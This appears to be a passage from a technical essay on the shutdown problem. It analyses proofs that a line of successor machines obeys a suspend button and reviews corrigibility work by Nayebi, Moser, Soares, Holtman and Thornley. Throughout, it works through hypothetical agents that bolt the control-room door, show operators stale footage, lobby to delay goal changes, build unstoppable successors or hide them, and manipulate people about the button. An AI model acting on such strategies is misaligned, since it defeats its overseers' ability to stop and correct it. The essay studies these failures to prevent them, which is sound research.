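Limiting proof length can also limit how far ahead the parent can establish safety. Suppose the parent knows only that T has no proof of a contradiction with a million symbols or fewer, and its successor has a 1,000-symbol proof of H*(y). If y misbehaves at some tick, a proof in T can refute H*(y) by simulating the history up to that tick. The two proofs together give a contradiction, but the parent can rule it out only if the simulation fits into the remaining 999,000 symbols or so. The parent can therefore conclude that y is safe only up to the last tick that such a simulation can reach.

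If the time horizon is limited, the parent may not need its successor's proofs, because it can check H* case by case. This check can also cover unlimited time if the world has finitely many states.

Take a factory with one machine, two levers and a list of eight permitted designs. Building a successor means replacing the current program with one from the list. The state of the factory consists of:

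- the button's position at the last four ticks (16 possibilities);
- the position of each lever (4 possibilities);
- ten bits of memory, including the output register (1,024 possibilities);
- the design now running (8 possibilities).

That makes 16 × 4 × 1,024 × 8 = 524,288 states. From each state, the factory can move to two others, depending on whether the button is up or down at the next tick. A program can start from the initial state and follow both moves from every state it reaches, marking each state so that it explores it only once. This takes at most about a million steps. If the program never reaches a state in which the button has been down for four ticks and the output is not zero, H* holds for the whole line of machines forever.

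T can carry out this search as a proof, and the search doesn't rely on anything the successor proves. However, every extra bit of memory doubles the number of states. With 20 bits instead of 10 there are over 500 million, and a successor with a gigabyte of memory is far out of reach. The parent also needs much more memory than its successor. Marking the states takes 524,288 bits, to check a machine that has ten. (Other search methods save memory but take longer.)

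The same thing happens with time if the parent runs every history separately. Suppose the parent has a million ticks for the check and can simulate one tick of its successor in each. It can check all histories of 15 ticks, which takes about 490,000 ticks, but not all histories of 16. A successor that runs for 15 ticks can check only 2 ticks of the next machine. The κ-tick construction avoided this shrinking horizon by proving a statement about an unspecified number of ticks, which simulation can't do.

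### Successors that inherit their values by definition

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* combines a limited horizon with agents that create other agents. In each round of Nayebi's game, an assistant can act, ask a person to approve an action, or shut down. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five utilities. From heaviest to lightest, these reward deferring to the person, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the ordinary task. The weights are far enough apart that a gain on the task can't make up for failing to defer.

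An agent can spawn a sub-agent by starting a new process with given code or weights. Every sub-agent must shut down on request, leave the switch alone, and spawn only sub-agents that do the same. Nayebi secures this by defining the spawn action so that the new process inherits the five utilities word for word. Because the parent never has to prove anything about a successor's reasoning, Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. But this definition does not establish everything that Check did for gated machines. For example, it does not show that the copied part really controls the motors, so a process could contain all five utilities and a planner that does not use them.

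Nayebi also allows for utilities that the agent has learned imperfectly and for a planner that makes mistakes. If ε measures the combined error, the chance that the assistant acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible within N rounds is at most

ε × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᴺ⁻¹).

Here C depends on the gaps between the weights. The discount factor γ is the value of a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now. The bound counts only the assistant's own moves. To cover a line of successors, the designers would have to add the failures of every sub-agent.

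The conditions on γ are also much stricter than the paper suggests. The theorem requires the fourth weight to be greater than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the first four. None of those four is smaller than the fourth, so 8γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1, which means that γ must be below one ninth. The paper says designers can meet the conditions by adjusting the weights as long as γ is below a limit, which it puts at one third in the most favourable case. With γ below one ninth, the agent gives little weight to the next round, and the sum in brackets exceeds 400 million after only ten rounds, so the bound is useless unless ε is tiny. For larger values of γ, Nayebi proposes clipping the rewards, which would need its own calculation.

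Inheritance guarantees nothing about agents that an outsider has altered, and Nayebi's undecidability result shows that no algorithm can judge all of them correctly. Nayebi lists three responses: restrict the agents to a class for which the question is decidable, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on layers of detection and response. He considers the first unlikely in practice, although a gate restricts agents in this way. He chooses the other two and limits the check to a fixed number of steps.

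The result for this limited check is stronger than its proof supports. Nayebi calls an agent safe if its probability of misbehaving within the horizon is exactly zero, and claims that a fast randomised algorithm can decide whether an agent is safe. But the algorithm in the proof runs the agent many times and accepts it if the estimated rate of misbehaviour is below one quarter, so an agent that ignores the button in 10% of runs would nearly always pass.

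Taking more samples would not fix the claim. Suppose the environment sets each variable in a 100-variable logical formula by tossing a coin, and the agent misbehaves exactly when the formula comes out true. Its probability of misbehaving is then zero only if no setting of the variables makes the formula true. If Nayebi's claim were correct as stated, a fast randomised algorithm could decide whether such a setting exists for every formula, which very few computer scientists believe possible.

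Sampling supports a weaker statement than H*. If three million independent runs show no violation, the designers can be about 95% confident that the violation rate is below one in a million, provided people press the button as they did in the test. H* requires the machine to obey after every possible sequence of presses, including the one sequence in 2¹⁰⁰ that sets off a hidden fault.

### Programs that run the test on themselves

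Whether a time limit helps depends partly on what the new program can do with the test it must pass. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider a test V(p, q) that always halts and decides whether to replace program p with program q. A program scores 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. They show that no such test accepts exactly the replacements that raise the score.

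Let p be a program that outputs 0, and let q be a program that runs V(p, q) and outputs 0 if V accepts q and 1 if V rejects it. Outputting 1 is an improvement on p and outputting 0 is not, so V is wrong either way. Kleene's recursion theorem, which is closely related to the diagonal lemma, lets q refer to its own text. The conclusion about the test alone is close to Rice's theorem, as Moser and colleagues acknowledge, but the proof also produces the program on which the test fails.

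The second theorem covers an easier task. A search procedure receives the code of a program that proposes candidates, and must return an improvement if the program proposes one. The procedure fails if the program proposes only copies of p and one other candidate, which runs the search procedure and outputs 0 exactly when the procedure chooses it. The procedure then either returns a candidate that is not an improvement or misses the only improvement.

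Randomising the test doesn't help. If a randomised test is right at least two thirds of the time on every input, an ordinary program can try every possible sequence of coin tosses and take the majority verdict, and the first theorem applies to that program. Keeping the test secret may stop a particular designer from finding the bad candidate, but that candidate still exists.

A parent whose only goal is to preserve the button can reject some good machines, as the gate does, and still meet that goal. For example, a machine that runs the parent's test on itself and ignores the button if it passes is harmless once the parent has rejected it. Moser and colleagues note that a gate that requires proofs can be sound, but that it misses infinitely many real improvements, because a program can list everything such a gate accepts but no program can list all the improvements.

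They recover both halves of the guarantee by adding limits. Their procedure examines at most B candidates, gives the proposing program a fixed number of steps to produce each one, and runs each candidate for at most t steps. It returns the first candidate that scores higher than p within t steps, or reports that there is none. With a thousand candidates and a million steps per candidate for each of the two stages, the search takes about two billion steps.

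The candidate that runs the search procedure is no longer a problem. To finish, it would have to simulate its own full run, which no program can do before that run ends. It therefore exceeds its t steps and scores 0. This defence works because the tester runs for longer than it allows any candidate to run. For the same reason, the horizon shrank when each machine in a line had to test the next.

The guarantee covers only the limited score, which is the score within t steps. Moser and colleagues give an example with no self-reference in which the limited score rises at every update while the true score falls. The first program solves all ten tasks, but none within t steps, so its limited score is 0. Each update makes the program solve one more task within t steps but stop solving another. After five updates, the limited score has risen from 0 to 5, and the true score has fallen from 10 to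 5.

Their remedy is to repeat the evaluation periodically with a larger limit, which would reveal the slow solutions that the updates had given up. For the suspend button, the larger test may come too late, because a machine that passes a test of 1,000 ticks can ignore the button at tick 1,001. The designers could add a fixed timer that cuts the motors' power before the tested period ends. Someone outside the line of successors, with more computing time than any machine in it, would then have to test each new machine before its timer starts.

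## Combining the suspend property with the agent's other goals

H* requires a machine to stay silent while the button is down but doesn't otherwise constrain its behaviour, so the designers have to add a goal G to get any work done. They could require the parent to prove, before it builds a machine y, both that H*(y) holds and that building y achieves G. But G causes difficulties that H* doesn't, and an agent that achieves less of its goal by obeying the button may look for a way round it.

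### Successors with extra aims

A parent of this kind can count on its successor only for what it has proved, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff observed in their 2013 paper. Suppose G is "at least 100 crates reach the loading dock". A successor that delivers 100 crates and also builds a tower of bricks achieves G, so the parent may approve it. That successor then requires both crates and a tower from any machine it approves, and it may approve one with a third aim. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff compare these added aims to barnacles.

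No generation gives up G, because a successor that delivers 100 crates and also builds a tower still delivers 100 crates. But after many generations, most of the factory's time and material may go into towers. A parent that insisted on the *best* possible successor would reject the tower if it reduced deliveries by even one crate. It would then have to prove that no other available design does better, which is much harder than proving that 100 crates will arrive.

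Extra aims (barnacles) can't undo the suspend property. A proof of H*(y) covers everything that y and its descendants might do, whatever their aims, so a machine that also aims to build towers still falls silent when suspended. H* also survives extra requirements to be silent. If one generation adds a requirement to be silent on Sundays, the next adds Mondays, and so on, the line stops working after seven additions, but H* still holds. An extra aim can still be dangerous in ways that H* doesn't cover, such as an aim to keep people out of the control room.

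### Doing nothing

An agent that can't find a proof can always stay silent and build nothing, which trivially satisfies H* but delivers no crates. It has to refuse to build y if it can prove G but not H*(y). If it can prove H*(y) but not G, building y risks only the goal, and the designers may decide to allow that.

Falling silent is safe only if the agent's earlier actions were safe. Suppose the agent switches on an unchecked crane at tick 50 and does nothing from tick 51 onward. The crane is a successor, and it may keep working after someone presses the suspend button. The agent therefore has to check every machine before building it, starting with the first.

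An agent that is nearly always idle creates a different risk. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, points out that if agents can be made safe to shut down only by making them useless, developers may choose useful agents that are not safe to shut down.

### What a machine can do before the press

Bolting the control-room door is one way a machine with a goal can prepare for a press without violating H*. It can also show the operator yesterday's camera footage, so that nobody sees a reason to press the button. Or, if it expects a press at six o'clock, it can open a valve at five so that a tank fills all night while every motor is still.

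The designers could add a condition against the valve, such as "nothing in the yard moves more than ten ticks after a press". A violation would show in a finite history, so the methods for proving H* would still work. Deciding which lasting effects to forbid is harder. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if someone presses the button when it has half finished a building. Stopping the heavy machinery at once might endanger people nearby, but taking the building down could keep parts of the agent running for days.

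The bolted door and the old pictures are harder to rule out with a formula. Much of the research on the shutdown problem is instead about giving the agent no reason to interfere.

### Utility indifference

One such design, which Soares and colleagues adapt from Stuart Armstrong, makes the agent indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. The agent has an ordinary utility function U_N and a second function U_S that rewards shutting down. It takes a first action a₁, makes an observation o that shows whether someone has pressed the button, and takes a final action a₂. Its overall utility is

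- U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if nobody has pressed the button;
- U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if somebody has.

The adjustment f is

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts what it expects from U_S. Since f doesn't depend on a₂, an agent that sees a press chooses its final action by U_S alone and shuts down. Before then, it expects the same utility with or without a press, so it won't give up any ordinary utility just to change the chance of a press.

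Whether the whole system stops can depend on what the agent built earlier, so U_S also depends on a₁. Even a heavy penalty in U_S for building an unstoppable crane does not deter the agent. Suppose crane software with a stop function is worth 100 units of U_N, and software without one is worth 101 because it takes less time to write. Let U_S be 0 if everything stops and −1,000,000 if the crane keeps going.

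- With the stop function, f is 100 − 0 = 100, so the agent gets 0 + 100 = 100 after a press.
- Without it, f is 101 + 1,000,000 = 1,000,101, so the agent gets −1,000,000 + 1,000,101 = 101 after a press.

The agent leaves out the stop function, because the adjustment refunds the whole penalty. Soares and colleagues prove that this always happens. However large the penalty in U_S, the agent won't give up any ordinary utility to make its successors obey the button.

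They trace the failure to a conflict between two of their five conditions. An agent that pursues its ordinary goal exactly as before will take the extra unit, but an agent that preserves its shutdown behaviour has to forgo it. They leave open how much the agent should give up to preserve that behaviour. Setting no limit would be a bad answer, because the agent might use up valuable resources checking over and over that it could still shut down. *Human Control* counts a shutdown problem as solved if the expected utility for humans is not negative, so it would accept an unstoppable crane that does enough good on average.

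Requiring a proof of H* gives a definite answer, although Soares and colleagues don't consider this. The agent uses whatever resources it needs to find a design and one valid proof, and then it can stop checking. The crane without a stop function is no longer an option, so its extra unit doesn't matter. The two methods can therefore work together, since the proof requirement excludes that crane and indifference removes the agent's reason to use any resources on bolting the door.

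The combination can still give the agent a reason to get the button pressed when things go badly. In another example from Soares and colleagues, the agent gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It can either watch or build a small arm that presses the button after tails. Under the formula, the agent values each choice by the units it expects if the button isn't pressed. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent values the arm at 10 and watching at 5. H* permits the arm, provided that everything stops acting in time after the press. An agent that couldn't reach the button might instead plan to do damage whenever things went badly, so that people would press it.

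According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's own version avoids the failure with the crane, but the agent still acts as if it had false beliefs and may take bad gambles.

### Holtman's safety layer

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) extends indifference to agents whose goals people can replace repeatedly. People use a terminal to upload a new reward function or to make the agent switch itself off. At each change, a balancing term makes up the difference between the reward the agent could expect under the old function and under the new one.

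Holtman tests this in a simulated car factory. The agent's first reward function values petrol cars twice as much as electric ones, and people plan to replace it after the agent's sixth action with one that penalises petrol cars. At each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and spend the remaining resources on lobbying to delay the change. Without the balancing term, the agent lobbies, and if it has enough influence, it delays the change for the whole simulation. It never lobbies when the term is added, however much influence it has.

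The layer doesn't solve the problem with successors. Holtman proves that the agent always acts as if its current reward function will never change. Such an agent doesn't value a successor's ability to receive updates or obey a stop command for its own sake. The remaining concerns Holtman lists include sub-agents without a stop button and an agent that takes the terminal apart for spare parts.

His earlier paper, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, shows how a gap in the shutdown goal can produce such a sub-agent. After a stop command, the goal penalises the production of finished petrol cars, so several of the paper's agents avoid building some kinds of unstoppable car-builder. But a sub-agent that makes only petrol engines incurs no penalty, so these agents have no incentive to give it a stop function. Holtman expects advanced agents will usually want sub-agents they can stop and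 redirect, even if they take some extra resources, and assumes this will be enough.

That assumption seems weak for a suspend button, because a sub-agent that its parent can stop may not stop for the operator. Suppose the engine line takes orders only from its parent. When someone presses the button, the parent must fall silent by the third tick, and after that, under H, it can't send even the order to stop. H* sets the same deadline for the engine line, so in practice the line needs its own connection to the button.

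### Agents that are neutral about shutdown

Thornley's 2024 theorems explain why useful agents tend to interfere with the button. Under some innocuous-seeming conditions, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause a press. Agents that discriminate finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Agents patient enough to be useful will also make sacrifices early on to influence the button later, and more patient agents will sacrifice more. Building a successor usually means working now for a later return, so an agent that finds this worthwhile is probably also patient enough to sacrifice something to influence the button.

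*Revisiting the shutdown problem* restates one of the theorems' conditions as requiring that the agent care only about the resulting prospects and not about whether it has manipulated the button. The theorems therefore wouldn't apply to an agent whose goal included leaving the button alone, though its designers would still have to define manipulation.

In Thornley's model, pressing the button shuts the agent down immediately, and the model ends there. It therefore does not cover a crane that keeps running after the press. Thornley also explicitly leaves subagents and self-modification out of his notion of shutdownability.

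*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between "lives" of the same length, measured by the number of steps before shutdown. Such an agent may prefer one ten-step life to another, but it has no preference between a ten-step life and a twenty-step life. Together with other conditions, this implies that the agent chooses what to do without considering how likely shutdown is at each time. It therefore won't give up anything it values to avoid shutdown. This can hold even if the agent has a badly chosen goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

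But a successor can outlive the agent. Suppose the paperclip-maker will be shut down after ten steps. It can make 100 paperclips, or it can make 90 and build an unstoppable machine that makes 1,000 more after the shutdown. If the later paperclips count toward its goal, the agent prefers to build the machine, and Thornley's condition allows this preference because the agent runs for ten steps either way. The condition removes one motive for secrecy, because the agent won't give up paperclips to avoid being shut down as a punishment. But if people would dismantle the machine and leave the agent running, the agent still has a reason to hide the machine.

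The designers could count a life as lasting until the last machine in the line stops. The two options would then usually lead to lives of different lengths, and the agent would have no preference between them. But an agent that lacks a preference in Thornley's sense chooses at random, so it might still sometimes build the unstoppable machine.

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* raises another worry about agents with gaps in their preferences. Such an agent might cause a button press in some situations and prevent one equally often in others, which would keep the overall chance of a press the same but give the agent outcomes it prefers. In a comment on the post, Thornley replies that resisting shutdown uses up resources the agent could use better elsewhere. That is a good argument when resisting takes extra work, such as bolting a door, but it works the other way for successors, since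 an agent saves resources by leaving out a stop function.

### A constraint or a goal

Researchers disagree about whether designers should impose a narrow constraint or make the agent want to be stoppable. Thornley favours the narrow constraint, arguing that simple conditions are easier to instil than complex human values. Even "don't resist shutdown" depends on those values, because avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resistance, while avoiding it by satisfying the user does not. H* needs no such distinction, because it refers only to commands, ticks and the position of a button. A parent can also rely on its successor's proofs of H* under a weaker assumption than most goals require.

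Soares and colleagues argue against restraining an agent that wants to resist. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. An agent that loses utility because of a ban has an incentive to search for actions the ban doesn't cover, and they consider any code that runs such a search dangerous, even if they expect the search to fail. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the appeal of making an AI want to suspend itself when the button is pressed. Such an AI would write its own suspend function if it didn't have one, and would preserve that behaviour in its successors.

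*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) goes further and proposes agents whose goal is to be shut down. Such an agent presses its off-button if it can reach it. If it can't, it might manipulate people into shutting it down, though Goldstein argues that this is not a serious problem. But the goal doesn't guarantee that the agent's successors will stop. The agent could even build an unstoppable machine to frighten people into shutting the agent itself down.

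This case tests both positions. A parent is choosing a design for a new machine, and there is a 10% chance that someone will press the stop button just before work begins. A machine with a stop circuit earns 100 units if nobody presses the button and nothing if someone does. A machine without the circuit earns 101 either way. The parent can spend 2 units to bolt the control-room door, which rules out a press. It can also press the button itself, at no cost.

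The first agent values only earnings. The second agent's goal also rewards stopping when somebody presses the button. If nobody presses it, the agent's score equals the earnings. If somebody presses it and every machine stops, the score is 95 units. If somebody presses it and any machine keeps running, the score is zero.

| What the parent does | Does H* hold? | Earnings only, 10% chance of a press | Supportive goal, 10% chance | Supportive goal, 0.5% chance |
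|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the circuit, leaves the button alone | Yes | 90 | 99.5 | 99.975 |
| Includes the circuit, bolts the door | Yes | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Includes the circuit, presses the button | Yes | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| Omits the circuit, leaves the button alone | No | 101 | 90.9 | 100.495 |
| Omits the circuit, bolts the door | No | 99 | 99 | 99 |

With no constraint, the first agent omits the circuit and gets 101. Having to prove H* rules out the last two rows, so the agent instead includes the circuit and bolts the door. Every machine will stop if someone presses the button, so the agent satisfies the constraint, but it defeats the constraint's purpose because nobody can reach the button.

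The second agent does better without any proof when the chance of a press is 10%. It includes the circuit and leaves the button alone. This works only if the reward for stopping is between 90 and 100 units. Below 90, the agent gains more by omitting the circuit and bolting the door, and above 100, it does best by pressing the button itself.

If the chance of a press falls to 0.5%, the second agent omits the circuit. Including the circuit and leaving the button alone would be worth more than omitting it only if the reward exceeded 199 units, but any reward above 100.495 makes the agent press the button itself. No reward makes the agent include the circuit and leave the button alone, so the supportive goal fails in a factory where people seldom need the button.

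Requiring both the proof and the supportive goal solves the problem in this case. The proof rules out the last two rows, and the agent then prefers the first row at either chance of a press. At a 10% chance, any reward between 80 and 100 is enough. But if bolting the door lowers utility by only 0.1 units, the reward has to be between 99 and 100. Soares and colleagues also say of their simplest design that the less utility the agent loses by manipulation, the closer the reward has to be to the utility available without a press.

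The reward also has to be right for each successor as the machines improve, whereas a parent can prove H* once for all its descendants. If a successor faces the same choice but can earn 1,000 units, its reward has to be between 980 and 1,000. With a reward of 95, it would bolt the door. The adjustment f would adapt automatically, but it would also bring back the incentive to build the arm that presses the button after tails.

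The toaster argument still partly applies to the combined design. At a 0.5% chance of a press, the proof requirement leaves the agent about half a unit worse off, so the agent would gain from finding a machine that the formula doesn't count as a successor, or a mistake in T's description of the factory. The designers can weaken this incentive by reducing how much the agent loses by including the stop circuit. If the agent lost nothing, any reward above zero would make it prefer to include the circuit.
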